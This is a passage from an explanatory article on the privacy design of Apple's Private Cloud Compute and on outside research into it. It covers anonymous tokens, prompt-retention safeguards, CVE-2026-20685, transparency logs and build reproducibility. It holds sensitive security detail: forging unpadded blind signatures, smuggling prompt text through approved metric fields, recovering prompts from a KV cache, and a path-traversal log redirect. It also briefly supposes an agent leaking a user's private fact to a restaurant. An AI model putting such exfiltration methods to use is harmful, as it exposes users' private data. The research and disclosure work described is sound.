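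Real systems use values of $N$ hundreds of digits long, because anyone can factor 33 into 3 and 11 and work out $d$. They also need padding, which means hashing the message and putting it into a set format before blinding it. Without padding, people could make new tokens by multiplying old ones. In the toy system, the signature on 5 is 14. Multiplying the signatures 16 and 14 gives 224, which leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33. That is a valid signature on 20, which the signer was never asked to sign. With padding, the product of two correctly formatted messages almost never has the correct format. Denis and colleagues cite a proof that someone who has obtained a certain number of signatures can't produce one more, given some assumptions about RSA and the hash function.

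The cryptography doesn't keep users anonymous if the signer uses a different key for each customer, because the key that verifies a token would then identify its owner. As with the gateway's encryption keys, users are anonymous only if many of them share the same key.

### Why PCC uses two kinds of token

PCC devices hold two kinds of token, and both use blind signatures. Dittmar and colleagues describe how a device obtains and spends them.

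The device first shows Apple's Identity Service that it is eligible. This is the only step that doesn't go through the relay, so Apple can identify the user and device. The Identity Service then issues a long-lived Token Granting Token, which the device presents through the relay to a separate Token Granting Service to receive a batch of one-time tokens. The Token Granting Service can limit how many one-time tokens it issues, or refuse a particular Token Granting Token, without identifying its owner.

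The device attaches a one-time token to the outside of each request, and the gateway checks it. Zhou and colleagues found that devices try to keep about 50 of these tokens in stock. In their tests, the one-time tokens expired after about 12 hours, while long-lived tokens lasted at least several days.

A single long-lived token could have authorized every request, but the gateway would then have received the same number each time. Even without the person's name, it could have built a history of when that person used PCC and which models they needed. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Apple added the one-time tokens, which are different for each request, to prevent this.

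Even so, the phone sends the long-lived token with every request, inside the encrypted part next to the prompt, where only the node can read it. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the one-time token would be enough to authorise the request. Apple included the long-lived token so that it could later add abuse controls, such as penalties for a token behind harmful requests, and has said that it doesn't currently use it for this. Including it already slightly reduces users' privacy, because each node that handles a request receives a number that stays the same for days.

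### Choosing nodes without knowing who is asking

The load balancer that offers the phone a set of nodes has no name, account or IP address for the user, only the information it needs to find a node with the right model. It therefore cannot target one person's requests to a particular machine.

Encrypting only for that set also limits how much a compromised node can read. Suppose, for illustration, that PCC had 1,000 nodes, one of them compromised, and that phones encrypted each request for five nodes chosen at random. The compromised node could decrypt 0.5% of all requests. If someone sent 140 requests, there would be about an even chance that the node could decrypt at least one.

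Over time, an attacker who compromised a node would get requests from many regular users. But they couldn't get a chosen person's requests any sooner, and they wouldn't know who had sent a request unless its text gave that away. Non-targetability makes a compromised node less useful to an attacker, but the requests that reach the node are still exposed.

An attacker who controlled both the load balancer and a node could direct far more traffic to that node. Apple says the selection of nodes is "statistically auditable", which presumably means that someone could detect a node being chosen too often. The attacker would still need the relay's help to single out a user by IP address.

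| Part of the system | What it receives | What it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | The user's and device's identity, and a blinded token to sign | The finished token, or any prompt |
| Relay | The phone's IP address, and the time and size of each message | The prompt, or a readable token |
| Token Granting Service | The long-lived token, and how often the device asks for more one-time tokens | The user's name, IP address or prompts |
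| Gateway and load balancer | The one-time token and routing information | The user's name, IP address or prompts |
| Node | The prompt and the long-lived token, and apparently the one-time token too | The user's name or IP address, unless the prompt contains them |

### Testing the tokens on the live service

Most of this description comes from Apple's own documents. In their May 2026 reverse-engineering study, Dittmar and colleagues at two German universities also tested how closely the description matched the real service. On a Mac with some security features switched off, they traced how Apple's programs pass tokens to one another, then changed the tokens and checked whether PCC still answered.

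They found that Apple's devices do follow the published protocol, with some departures in how the system handles tokens.

The most important finding for privacy concerns a link between the two tokens. In the standard design, each token contains a random number. In PCC, the number in a one-time token is a hash of the long-lived token joined to an extra random value, called a salt:

$$\text{number in one-time token} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{long-lived token} \,\|\, \text{salt})$$

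Anyone who has both tokens and the salt can repeat the calculation and confirm that the two tokens belong together. Apple's published code suggests that the node receives all three. The gateway has only the one-time token, so it can't confirm the match.

A node could therefore tell that two requests came from the same device. It could probably do this without the salt, by matching the long-lived token in both requests, but the salt also links that token to the one-time tokens the gateway has handled. Neither the salt nor the long-lived token reveals a name, but several anonymous prompts together may identify someone when one alone would not, for example if one mentions an employer, another a street and a third a rare illness. An attacker would have to compromise the nodes themselves to exploit this, and a single compromised node would receive only a small part of what any one person sends.

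According to Apple's code, the salt lets a node check that a one-time token really came from the long-lived token beside it. But when Dittmar and colleagues replaced one or both kinds of token with tokens from another Mac, PCC answered every time, so the servers evidently weren't making the check that Apple had documented. Users were exposed to the linking while Apple got no benefit from it. The experiment was also reassuring, because the swapped tokens should have failed if Apple had secretly tied tokens to devices and enforced this.

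PCC also accepted the same one-time token between two and five times before rejecting it. The researchers restarted the computer and invalidated the long-lived token to rule out an old connection or a newly issued token as the cause. To enforce single use, the gateway must keep a record of every used token until it expires, and a delay in sharing that record between servers might explain the result. The flaw wastes a little of Apple's computing time. It would harm privacy only if a phone reused a token, because the gateway could then link the two requests. Apple's software normally doesn't reuse tokens.

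The study also tested which parts of the long-lived token the servers check. The token has five fields: its type, a random number, a description of what the token is for, an identifier for Apple's signing key, and the signature. PCC refused requests when the researchers blanked out the description or the key identifier. It accepted requests with any or all of the other three fields blank, which revealed that it lets invalid signatures through.

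The weakness doesn't let unauthorised users into PCC, because each request still needs a valid one-time token, and it doesn't expose anyone's prompts. It would matter if Apple started using long-lived tokens to penalise abuse, since an abuser could send a meaningless one.

Zhou and colleagues examined Apple's published code and reached a slightly different conclusion. They found that the node does validate the long-lived token, including its signature, but that the request continues even when validation fails because a setting is off by default. If so, a completely blank token should have worked, but it failed in Dittmar and colleagues' test. Some other step may reject badly formed tokens, or the live servers may differ from the published code. Apple doesn't provide reproducible builds, so outsiders can't easily settle the question. Both studies found that an invalid signature doesn't stop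 a request.

### Limits on anonymous use

Dittmar and colleagues also tested the quality of Apple's model, using more than 40,000 requests and over 60 long-lived tokens, according to their conference slides. They ran into two of Apple's usage limits. One long-lived token worked for about 1,000 requests, then stopped working until the next day. A second, less predictable limit disabled a token for one to two months, and 400 consecutive requests in a day once triggered it. The researchers suspect that Apple periodically looks for tokens with unusually heavy use.

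The limits show that Apple can restrict usage without knowing who the users are. They also imply that Apple keeps some record of how much each long-lived token is used, though it needn't include a name or any prompts. Because the limits apply to tokens rather than people, and a single device could obtain six long-lived tokens in a row before Apple refused to issue more, the real limit for a determined user is higher than 1,000.

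The model's answers didn't depend on the researchers' earlier prompts. This fits Apple's claim that nodes don't keep prompts, but it is weak evidence, since a server could store a prompt without using it in a later answer.

The researchers reported all the vulnerabilities to Apple before submitting their paper. Apple acknowledged the reports and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. That seems defensible for the reused tokens and the unchecked signatures, because the main risk is to Apple's own resources. It is harder to defend for the salt. Apple could either perform the check the salt is meant for or stop sending the salt to the node.

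### Stolen tokens

Apple responded differently to an attack demonstrated by Zhou and colleagues, in which malicious software copies the tokens from one person's Mac for use on another. The software needs no administrator rights, but the victim has to click "Allow" on a system prompt. In a test on the researchers' own machines, a Mac that had used up its allowance could use PCC again as soon as it had the stolen tokens. When the thief used up the victim's allowance too, the victim's Mac showed only a message that Apple Intelligence was currently unavailable.

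The thief can use the service for free but can't see the victim's prompts or Apple's answers to them. However, the privacy design makes the theft harder to deal with. PCC doesn't check which device a token came from, and the relay hides the thief's address from Apple. The victim also can't cancel a stolen token and has to wait for it to expire.

Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* reports that Apple paid the researchers a bounty and assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-43509. In macOS 26.2, Apple moved the tokens to a part of the Mac's password store that programs can read only with special permission from Apple. Zhou and colleagues consider this a partial fix because an attacker with deeper access to the Mac can still get the tokens. Apple has told them that it is working on further patches. The researchers argue that a full solution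 would tie each token cryptographically to its rightful user. Apple would have to do this without giving its servers a new way to recognise the device.

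## How a server is kept from storing or exporting prompts

Cryptography can't force a PCC node to delete a prompt, so deletion depends on the node's software. A signed receipt sent to the phone wouldn't prove that the prompt was gone, because the node could sign it while a second copy was still on its disk.

Apple built a server with very few places to store a prompt and very few ways to export one. Apple says it designed the software to protect users' data even when the code contains mistakes, so most of the measures below back up another measure that might fail.

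### Where a copy could survive

*Confidential AI on Kubernetes*, a guide from the cloud software vendor CloudOptimo, gives the example of a clinician who types a question containing a patient's name and medical history. For a few hundred milliseconds, the text sits unencrypted in the memory of the program that runs the model. It may also end up in temporary buffers, logs, and traces (records of a request's path through the system), where it can remain long after the request ends.

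| Place | How a prompt could get there | What PCC does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Network buffers | Machines between the phone and the node hold each message briefly | These machines receive only encrypted text, and nobody can extract the node's private key |
| Model weights | A company could train the model on users' prompts | The node protects the model's files against changes |
| Working memory and caches | The model needs the prompt and its own intermediate results while it writes | The node deletes them after answering and periodically discards the whole memory area |
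| Disk | A program may write a temporary file | The node loses the disk's encryption key at every reboot |
| Logs and metrics | An error message may quote the prompt | Only logs in a format approved in advance can leave the node |
| Crash reports | A report may include the failed program's memory | The node has no interactive debugger, and the limits on logs presumably keep raw memory from leaving |
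| Outside tools | The model may need to look something up or contact another service | Some tools run on other PCC nodes, and some lookups hide what the node is looking for |

Inference reads a model's weights without changing them, so answering a prompt doesn't store it in the weights. Companies improve their models by saving conversations and training on them later, which they can't do if they keep no prompts. Dittmar and colleagues describe this practice as a major difference between PCC and services such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

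### Clearing memory and disk

When the inference program finishes a request, it deletes the request's data. But programs often mark memory as free without wiping it, and a bug can later expose the data still there. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let anyone on the internet read leftover memory from many web servers, including passwords, by asking for more data than the server should have returned.

Apple wrote the parts of PCC that receive and distribute requests in Swift, a language that prevents most errors of this kind. They also handle a new request in a separate address space, the memory that one running program can use. If a malicious request takes over the first program it reaches, the attacker still has to break into another program to get at the rest of the node's work.

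Apple also recycles the address spaces that handle users' data, which discards anything left by earlier requests. Because it does this only periodically, an attacker who took over the inference program might find remnants of recent requests and could read new ones as they arrived.

Deleting a file from a disk has a similar weakness, because the computer usually removes only the record of where the file was and leaves its contents until something overwrites them. PCC addresses this by encrypting everything on the node's data volume, the part of the disk that programs can write to. The Secure Enclave picks a new random key at every reboot and never saves it. After a reboot, the old data is still physically on the volume, but nobody can decrypt it. Security engineers call this cryptographic erasure.

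Someone who removed a server's disk would therefore get nothing readable. But the key doesn't stop software on a running node from reading the volume, so a prompt that a program wrote to disk by mistake would remain there until the next reboot.

### Repairing a server without looking inside

Apple built PCC without a remote shell, interactive debugging, or the usual tools for inspecting a running system. Nobody can turn on Developer Mode, the setting that allows debugging on Apple's other devices.

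PCC's list of approved programs would stop someone with shell access from loading new software. They could still misuse the programs already on the node, for example to copy a file, and Apple thought that such open-ended access would give attackers too many options.

The rule still stood two years later. ConductAtlas' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Security Guide*, a record of the guide as it stood in August 2026, quotes a ban on privileged interfaces that might let Apple's site reliability staff (the engineers who keep the service running) bypass the privacy guarantees. The contents list that ConductAtlas copied also includes a chapter on "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", so engineers have some means of investigating a fault.

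Preventing a server from storing or exporting prompts probably makes repairs slower. If a prompt crashes the inference program, engineers can't access the server to read the prompt. They presumably have to reproduce the crash on a test machine with invented prompts, which may be hard if the original was unusual.

Prompts are more likely to leak through logs, because every large service needs logs and sends them off the server by design. On most servers, a log is a text file that any program can add lines to. A programmer investigating failed requests might have the server log "could not process" followed by the request itself, and the company would then store users' prompts for as long as it keeps its logs.

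Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) has no general-purpose log, so a programmer who carelessly wrote code to log a prompt would have no such log to write it to. A node can send out only logs and metrics whose structure Apple has specified in advance and audited, with several independent layers of review. An entry might contain the number of tokens in a prompt and the time the answer took.

Limiting output to approved fields protects better against accidental leaks than deliberate ones. If an approved field accepts any whole number from 0 to 65,535, a malicious program could use it to export two characters at a time, since two characters with 256 possible values each give 65,536 combinations. A 300-character prompt would fit into 150 entries that looked like ordinary measurements. The attacker would first have to get the program through Apple's review and onto the public list of software.

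### Conversations and cached prompts

PCC began with tasks such as summarising an email, where each request is independent of the others. A chatbot needs the earlier messages in a conversation, and a server that retains nothing between requests can't supply them.

The simplest solution is for the user's device to keep the conversation and send all of it again with each new message. The server can then forget everything after each answer, but it has to do a lot of repeated work. Suppose that each exchange adds 300 tokens. The first request contains 300 tokens and the tenth contains 3,000, so over ten exchanges the server reads

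$$300 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 16{,}500 \text{ tokens},$$

although the conversation is only 3,000 tokens long.

For every token it reads, a language model computes two sets of numbers at each layer, called keys and values, and uses them when it writes later tokens. Such models need these stored numbers, known as the KV cache, while they write an answer. With prompt caching, the server also keeps the cache afterwards, so that the next request that begins with the same text can reuse it instead of repeating the computation.

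The cache is much bigger than the text. In Llama 3 8B, each token needs a key and a value at each of 32 layers. Each key or value consists of 1,024 numbers, and each number normally takes two bytes:

$$2 \times 32 \times 1{,}024 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}.$$

A prompt of 2,000 tokens, which takes up less than 10 kilobytes or so as text, therefore needs about 260 megabytes. Memory on graphics processors is expensive, so services have a reason to move their caches to cheaper storage, where copies may last longer. WEKA's *Your KV Cache Is Now Part of the Attack Surface* warns that prompts, documents, the results from tools and the model's reasoning all pass through the cache. (WEKA sells data storage, so it has an interest in the subject.)

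Saving a KV cache is in effect saving the prompt, because someone who has the model's weights can recover the prompt from the cache one token at a time. They can run the model on each possible first token, see which one produces the first entry in the cache, and repeat this for each later token. Llama 3 has about 128,000 possible tokens, few enough to try them all.

Apple's requirement that no trace of a request remain after the answer seems to rule out keeping a user's cache between requests. A provider can safely cache the fixed instructions it puts before every prompt, since these contain nothing from users. Sharing a cache of users' text among users is riskier, even if nobody can read the cache, because an unusually fast response may reveal that someone else recently sent the same words.

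Apple has since added features that need to retain some data between requests. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a large expansion of the PCC security guide on 7 July, and the new contents list includes a "Multi-Turn Agent" for conversations and tasks that use tools. The agent works over a persistent connection, with "bounded cross-request state". The node presumably keeps part of the conversation while the connection is open, with a limit on how much it keeps or for how long.

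In 2024 Apple promised that a node would keep users' data only until it returned its response. Apple seems to have weakened that promise for these conversations, so that the data stays until the conversation ends.

The change may still reduce the risk from a compromised node. In the earlier illustration, one of 1,000 nodes is compromised, and the phone encrypts each request for five nodes chosen at random. If the phone sends 20 messages separately, each containing the conversation so far, there is about a 9.5% chance that the compromised node can decrypt at least one. If the phone chooses its five nodes once and keeps the connection open, the chance is 0.5%, but if the compromised node is among those five, it can decrypt the entire conversation.

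Data that has to last for weeks must be stored outside the node. It can stay on the user's device, or a server can store it encrypted, with only the user's devices holding the key. In both cases, the device has to supply the relevant parts again whenever the model needs them, so the node does not need to retain them.

### Agents that call other services

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using other programs called tools. Each tool that receives part of a prompt is another place where a copy could remain.

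Apple keeps some tools inside the attested boundary. According to the contents list, a program called PCC Agent runs on "proxy nodes" and coordinates tools on other PCC nodes. One tool turns text into speech, and another decodes compressed images and video separately from the programs that use them, because an attacker could hide malicious data in a video file. A "Private Filter Service" checks whether an item is probably on a list without sending the query outside the boundary. More machines handle the user's data this way, but they are all PCC nodes, and nodes check one another's attestations for the phone.

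Other tools need databases outside the boundary. PCC's Visual Lookup, which identifies things in pictures, uses private information retrieval to fetch a record without revealing which one. A common version relies on homomorphic encryption, which is still too slow to run a whole language model.

Suppose the database holds four records, 12, 7, 30 and 5, and the node wants the third. It sends the database four encrypted numbers: 0, 0, 1 and 0. The database multiplies each record by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the results:

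$$12 \times 0 + 7 \times 0 + 30 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 = 30.$$

The database computes the sum without decrypting anything, so it can't identify which number was the 1, and it returns an encrypted 30 that only the node can decrypt. The sum has to include every record, because leaving one out would require evidence that the node hadn't requested it. Large databases therefore require a lot of computation.

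Private retrieval can't help when the other service has to read the data to act on it. Cryptography Engineering's *Apple's Siri AI, or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent with access to everything its user knows about a friend called Mike, including that he has an allergy and is having an affair. PCC can keep both facts from Apple while the model works on them. But if the user asks the agent to book a dinner with Mike, the restaurant may need to know about the allergy, and that information then leaves the protected system for a company that can store it indefinitely.

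The user also has to trust the agent to pick the right fact. The model could put the affair in the booking request even if every PCC node worked as Apple intended and the attestation was valid. Limiting logs wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to send messages to restaurants. An app could ask the user to approve each message before sending it, but people who use an agent to save time may not read the messages carefully.

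### CVE-2026-20685: a flaw in how nodes start

On 31 July 2026 the security company Sentry described a way to bypass some of PCC's limits on exporting data. Its founder, Drinor Selmanaj, had found a flaw (CVE-2026-20685) in the program that sets up a node when it starts, and Apple had paid a $150,000 reward for the discovery.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the program darwin-init runs with root privileges, which give it almost unlimited rights over the node's files. It fetches the node's settings, downloads software bundles, unpacks and installs them, and then restarts everything except the core of the operating system. It does all this before the programs that enforce PCC's normal restrictions are running.

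The flaw was a path traversal, a well-known mistake in programs that unpack archives. An archive contains a name for each file, and the program is supposed to put all the files in one folder. But a name can include an instruction to go up to the folder above. If the program doesn't check for this, whoever made the archive can write files almost anywhere.

Two other safeguards might have caught the problem. In Apple's published source code, the function that should have validated a bundle's settings was empty. Apple's program could also compare each bundle with an expected hash, but this was optional, so an attacker who supplied the settings could leave the hash out.

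Selmanaj used the flaw to plant a settings file for the service that sends out a node's logs, redirecting them to his own server. Because Apple's own logging program sent the logs, he didn't need to run his own software on the node, which PCC's list of approved programs should have blocked.

Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) refers to an attacker "in a privileged network position". GCVE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), another entry for the flaw, specifies access to an adjacent network but no password and no action by a user. The attacker would presumably have had to control what a node downloads as it starts, which someone sending prompts from a phone couldn't do. A data centre employee or a criminal who had already broken into the network might have managed it, and PCC is supposed to protect users from both. These network positions may become harder to guard now that Apple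 is extending PCC to Google's data centres, where another company runs the network.

Selmanaj didn't obtain the text of any prompt. According to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*, the redirected logs contained the name of the app behind each request, the type of task, request identifiers, information that groups devices, the token counts of the prompt and answer, and detailed timings. Comments in Apple's source code reportedly mark some of this as information that programs shouldn't log publicly. An attacker could have learned that someone had used a particular app to process a very long text, but not who they were or what the text was about.

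All the tests ran in Apple's research environment, which runs PCC software on a researcher's own Mac, so no real user's data was involved. Production nodes may not have sent exactly the same fields. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed no known use of the flaw by attackers in its assessment, which is included in Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026).

Attestation probably wouldn't have revealed the tampering. Clubic's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* reports that Selmanaj compared the attestations of a tampered node and a clean one and found them identical. The Space Lab's *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Let a Researcher Write Files as Root* (2026) limits this finding to the fields he could inspect. PCC's attestation covers the approved software but apparently not files on the writable data volume, even when those files change what the software does. Trail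 of Bits had found the same kind of gap in WhatsApp's Private Processing a year earlier.

The disk's temporary key didn't help either. darwin-init restarts only the node's programs, and the key changes only when the Secure Enclave itself reboots, so the planted file survived. A full reboot should have erased the file, and an attacker would then have had to repeat the attack.

Apple fixed the flaw in PCC release 5E290.3 by checking file paths properly. The public record dates from 18 May, more than two months before Sentry published the details. In its short description, Apple mentions only the path check, not whether attestation now covers the settings files on the data volume. If attestation doesn't cover them, another flaw that let someone write to the same place could also go unnoticed.

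The official severity score was 6.5 out of 10, or medium. Several news reports attribute the score to Apple, but GCVE lists it as coming from a secondary source. The score is based on a high impact on confidentiality and no impact on integrity, which covers an attacker's ability to alter things. The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with a flaw that let someone write files with root privileges, so 6.5 may be too low. The reward was well below the $2 million that Apple's bounty programme can pay for a single finding. That seems reasonable, since Apple reserves the largest PCC rewards for flaws that expose users' data and requests outside the protected system, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, and Selmanaj demonstrated only a leak of information about requests.

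Sentry said in July that a more detailed technical paper would follow within weeks, but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December.

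## What publishing the server software lets outsiders check

Selmanaj found the flaw in PCC's startup program by running Apple's server software on a Mac, which few cloud companies would let anyone do. Apple publishes PCC's finished programs, some of their source code, tools for analyzing the programs, and a record of every release. Each lets outsiders check something different, but they protect users only if someone does the checking.

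### How a transparency log works

A phone sends prompts only to nodes whose measurement appears in Apple's transparency log. The log uses hashes to make deletions detectable, so outsiders could detect it if Apple briefly listed a harmful release and then deleted it.

The idea of a public log comes from web security, where certificate authorities issue certificates that vouch for a website's identity. An authority that makes a mistake or gets hacked can vouch for an impostor. In *RFC 9162*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe public logs of these certificates that anyone can audit, and they intend browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't logged. The IETF, which publishes internet standards, acknowledges that the logs only help people find bad certificates and don't themselves prevent them. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* describes a similar log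 for the operating system on Pixel phones.

These logs use a Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating the pairing step until one hash remains. That last hash, the root, depends on every entry in the log.

The toy hash function from the attestation example works here too. It joins two two-digit numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose a log has eight entries:

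| Level | Hashes, from left to right |
|---|---|
| Eight entries | 12, 45, 80, 31, 07, 64, 52, 19 |
| Four pairs | 81, 77, 85, 78 |
| Two halves | 29, 42 |
| Root | 32 |

The operator signs the root and gives it to everyone. A phone now wants to know whether 64, the sixth entry, is in the log. It doesn't need the other seven entries. The operator sends it three hashes: 07 (the neighbouring entry), 78 (the last pair) and 29 (the first half). The phone then works its way up to the root:

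$$0764 \to 85, \qquad 8578 \to 42, \qquad 2942 \to 32.$$

The result matches the signed root, so the entry is in the log. The three hashes used to check this are called an inclusion proof. If a node reported 44, the measurement of the tampered server in the earlier example, the same hashes would lead to 69 and the phone would refuse to send anything. With a real hash function, nobody could find a different set of hashes that leads from 44 to 32. Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

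Auditors use a consistency proof to check that the operator hasn't changed older entries, which an inclusion proof doesn't show. Suppose a researcher saved the root, 29, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight entries, the operator sends the researcher 42, the hash of the newer half, and the researcher confirms that 29 and 42 hash together to the new root, 32. If the operator had replaced the third entry, 80, with 20, the first half would hash to 43 and the new root would be 74. With a real hash function, the operator couldn't find any number that combines with the saved 29 to produce that root.

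A dishonest operator could still keep two logs, one for a chosen victim and one for everybody else, each consistent with itself. Apple forbids this in its rules for companies that run certificate logs, but people can only catch it by comparing the roots they have received. Dittmar and colleagues mention that users can review transparency records on their own devices, so a suspicious user could compare these with the public log, though few people will. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes logs in which trusted code maintains the latest state and runs where the operator can't interfere with it.

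The same paper points out that a log is useful only if every relevant event goes into the log that people inspect. Even a perfect log wouldn't have revealed the settings file that Selmanaj planted, because the file apparently didn't change the node's attestation.

### What Apple publishes, and when

In 2024 Apple promised to log the measurements of all code running on PCC and to publish the software image of every production release, including the operating system and applications. Apple also left the bootloader and Secure Enclave firmware in these images unencrypted, which it had not done for any other platform. Researchers can hash the images they download and confirm that the hashes match the log.

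Apple's Virtual Research Environment runs this software in a virtual machine on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. Apple adapted the startup process and the kernel for the virtual machine, but the programs above them run as they would on a node. Researchers can start any release whose files are available, send it prompts, change its code and watch it with a debugger. The contents list copied by ConductAtlas also mentions a research variant of the software and a way to replace some of PCC's applications with stand-ins that the researcher controls. The environment runs demonstration models, so researchers can learn little from it about the model that answers real requests.

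Apple also publishes source code for selected components, under a licence that limits its use. The released code includes the programs that create and check attestations, the part of the phone's software that enforces the log check, and the filter that controls which logs may leave a node.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026), Apple promised to publish all the binaries for the nodes in Google's data centres and to give researchers access to live nodes in a "research mode" through its bounty programme. Apple is presumably offering live nodes because a Mac can't imitate a server with Intel and Nvidia chips well enough. It said details of the research programme would follow later that year.

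Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, or less if "relevant software updates" come out sooner. The delay probably protects iPhones. PCC's operating system shares its foundations with iOS and macOS, so a fix in a PCC image could show attackers a vulnerability that Apple hadn't yet patched in iPhones.

In *PCC VRE*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer had checked the log successfully but couldn't download the files for release 41303. An Apple engineer replied that Apple hadn't yet published the files for any of the ten latest releases, the only ones the research tool lists by default, and advised the developer to look further back. Outsiders therefore couldn't yet inspect the newest software, which was probably handling most people's prompts.

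Phones won't send prompts to a node whose measurement isn't in the log, but nothing in Apple's description suggests that they check whether Apple has made the matching software available to download, as it promised. If Apple stopped publishing the software, researchers would notice, but phones would presumably keep sending prompts.

### What Apple pays for a flaw

Apple listed these maximum rewards for PCC in October 2026:

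| What the researcher demonstrates | Maximum reward |
|---|---|
| A remote attack that runs unsigned code with any permissions in the PCC software | $1,000,000 |
| A remote attack that obtains request data, or sensitive information about requests, outside the protected system | $250,000 |
| Access to such data from a privileged position in the network | $150,000 |
| Running unattested code from a privileged position in the network | $100,000 |
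| Accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration problem | $50,000 |

Apple's reward amounts are the same as in October 2024, so Selmanaj's $150,000 was the most Apple offers for an attack from inside the network.

In late 2025, Apple doubled its top reward for iPhone flaws to $2 million, for attacks comparable to the spyware that governments buy. MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025) reports that Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers since 2020. The maximum reward for PCC is half the iPhone maximum, which seems a little low for a system that handles so many people's requests, although a hacked phone reveals far more about its owner than a hacked node does.

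The rules favour people who can demonstrate a complete attack, because Apple pays only the first person to submit a full report with a reliable way to reproduce the problem. It pays nothing if the finder publishes the flaw before Apple has fixed it. That is normal for honest mistakes, because early publication would help criminals. The condition is awkward for a researcher who finds a backdoor that looks deliberate, because to be paid they would have to report it privately to the company that might have put it there. They would presumably give up the money and publish.

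### Hash, binary, source and rebuild

Companies that say their server software is "transparent" may be offering very different kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What outsiders can check | What they still have to trust | Does PCC provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Whether a server runs a listed release | What the release does | Yes |
| Inspectable binary | What the program does, by running it and taking it apart | That somebody has found any serious problem | Yes, within 90 days |
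| Readable source code | How the program is supposed to work | That the company built the running program from this code | Only for selected parts |
| Reproducible build | Whether this source code produces the running program | The build tools, the chip makers' firmware and the reviewers' skill | No |

A hash on its own commits a company to one exact program without revealing anything about it. If the company later denies having run a program, researchers who get a copy can prove that it did.

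A binary is a finished program, stored as instructions for the processor. Programmers give functions descriptive names, such as "delete_request", and these names, called symbols, can stay in the binary. Dittmar and colleagues report that Apple's binaries contain no symbols, so researchers have to work out what each function does from its instructions. This is slow, but they are studying the program that actually runs.

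Source code is much easier to read than binaries, but it can mislead, as with the signature check that Apple's live servers apparently skip. *πCreds* (2026), a paper on proving facts about private data and software, argues that PCC's users have to trust Apple's internal auditing of its unreleased source code. This is slightly too pessimistic, because outsiders can still study those parts as binaries, although doing so takes more time and skill.

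With a reproducible build, anyone can turn the source code into a program bit-for-bit identical to the company's. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* gives the example of the USB Armory, a computer the size of a USB stick. Each entry in its log identifies a version of the source code, the tools that built it and the hash of the result, so anyone can repeat the build and compare the hashes.

Rebuilding ordinary software from its source code rarely produces an identical binary. A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a binary, may insert the current date into the program. If Apple builds a release on Monday and a researcher builds the same code on Tuesday, the two programs will then have different hashes. The researcher can't tell from the hashes alone whether a date or a backdoor caused the difference. File paths, the order in which the computer reads files, and random identifiers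 can also change the hash.

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often developers of TEE software solve these problems. They collected 115 deployments from a public list of projects for Intel's SGX technology and from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. For 88 of them, the source code, a reference to compare it with, or both were unpublished, so outsiders couldn't try to reproduce the measurement. The researchers compiled 25 of the remaining 27 and reproduced the correct measurement for ten, three of them only after the developers supplied unpublished information. In total, about 91% of the 115 deployments couldn't be reproduced.

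That figure may make the field look worse than it is. Wilde and colleagues counted a project as active if anyone had changed its code since January 2020, so their sample probably includes some half-abandoned ones. But ten of the 12 SGX developers they interviewed said they neither prioritised nor considered reproducibility. Apple is unusually open by the standards of this sample, even without reproducible builds.

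*Kettle* (2026) describes attestable builds, in which a company compiles its software inside a TEE. The hardware then signs a record of which source code went in and which program came out. Outsiders can check the signature instead of repeating the build, but they have to trust the TEE's hardware. They also need to know that the build software is genuine, so somebody still has to reproduce it at least once.

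Attestation can also help when a company won't show its source code to anyone. In one proposal in *πCreds*, the company submits the code to an auditing program inside a TEE, which issues a certificate linking the audit result to the code's hash. *Attestable Audit* (2026) has a similar goal. This approach might suit Apple, or a provider that wants to keep the weights of a misuse classifier secret. However, the certificate is only as reliable as the audit, and a program that looks for known vulnerabilities could easily miss a new kind of backdoor.

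Even in a fully reproducible system, nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the processor's lowest-level firmware. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) notes that this firmware is closed on both AMD's and Intel's confidential computing chips. The paper treats this as tolerable, partly because the firmware is the same for every user of the hardware, so a cloud operator can't give one victim a special version.

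### Two approved programs, one of which kept the photo

In *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a demonstration of how little log membership proves by itself. It concerns Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies that a photo came from a real iPhone camera. The phone sends the camera's raw data to PCC, where a program checks it and turns it into an ordinary picture, so the program has to see the photo.

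The researchers wrote two programs that resize and return a photo, and put both on a list of approved software. One also trained a small AI model on each photo and kept the gradient, the set of numbers that determines how training adjusts the model. Across 27 photos, both programs passed the same checks and returned identical files.

The gradient gave the picture away. For one unit in the model's first layer, with inputs $x_i$, weights $w_i$, a bias $b$ and an error signal $\delta$, the gradients are

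$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = \delta x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta,$$

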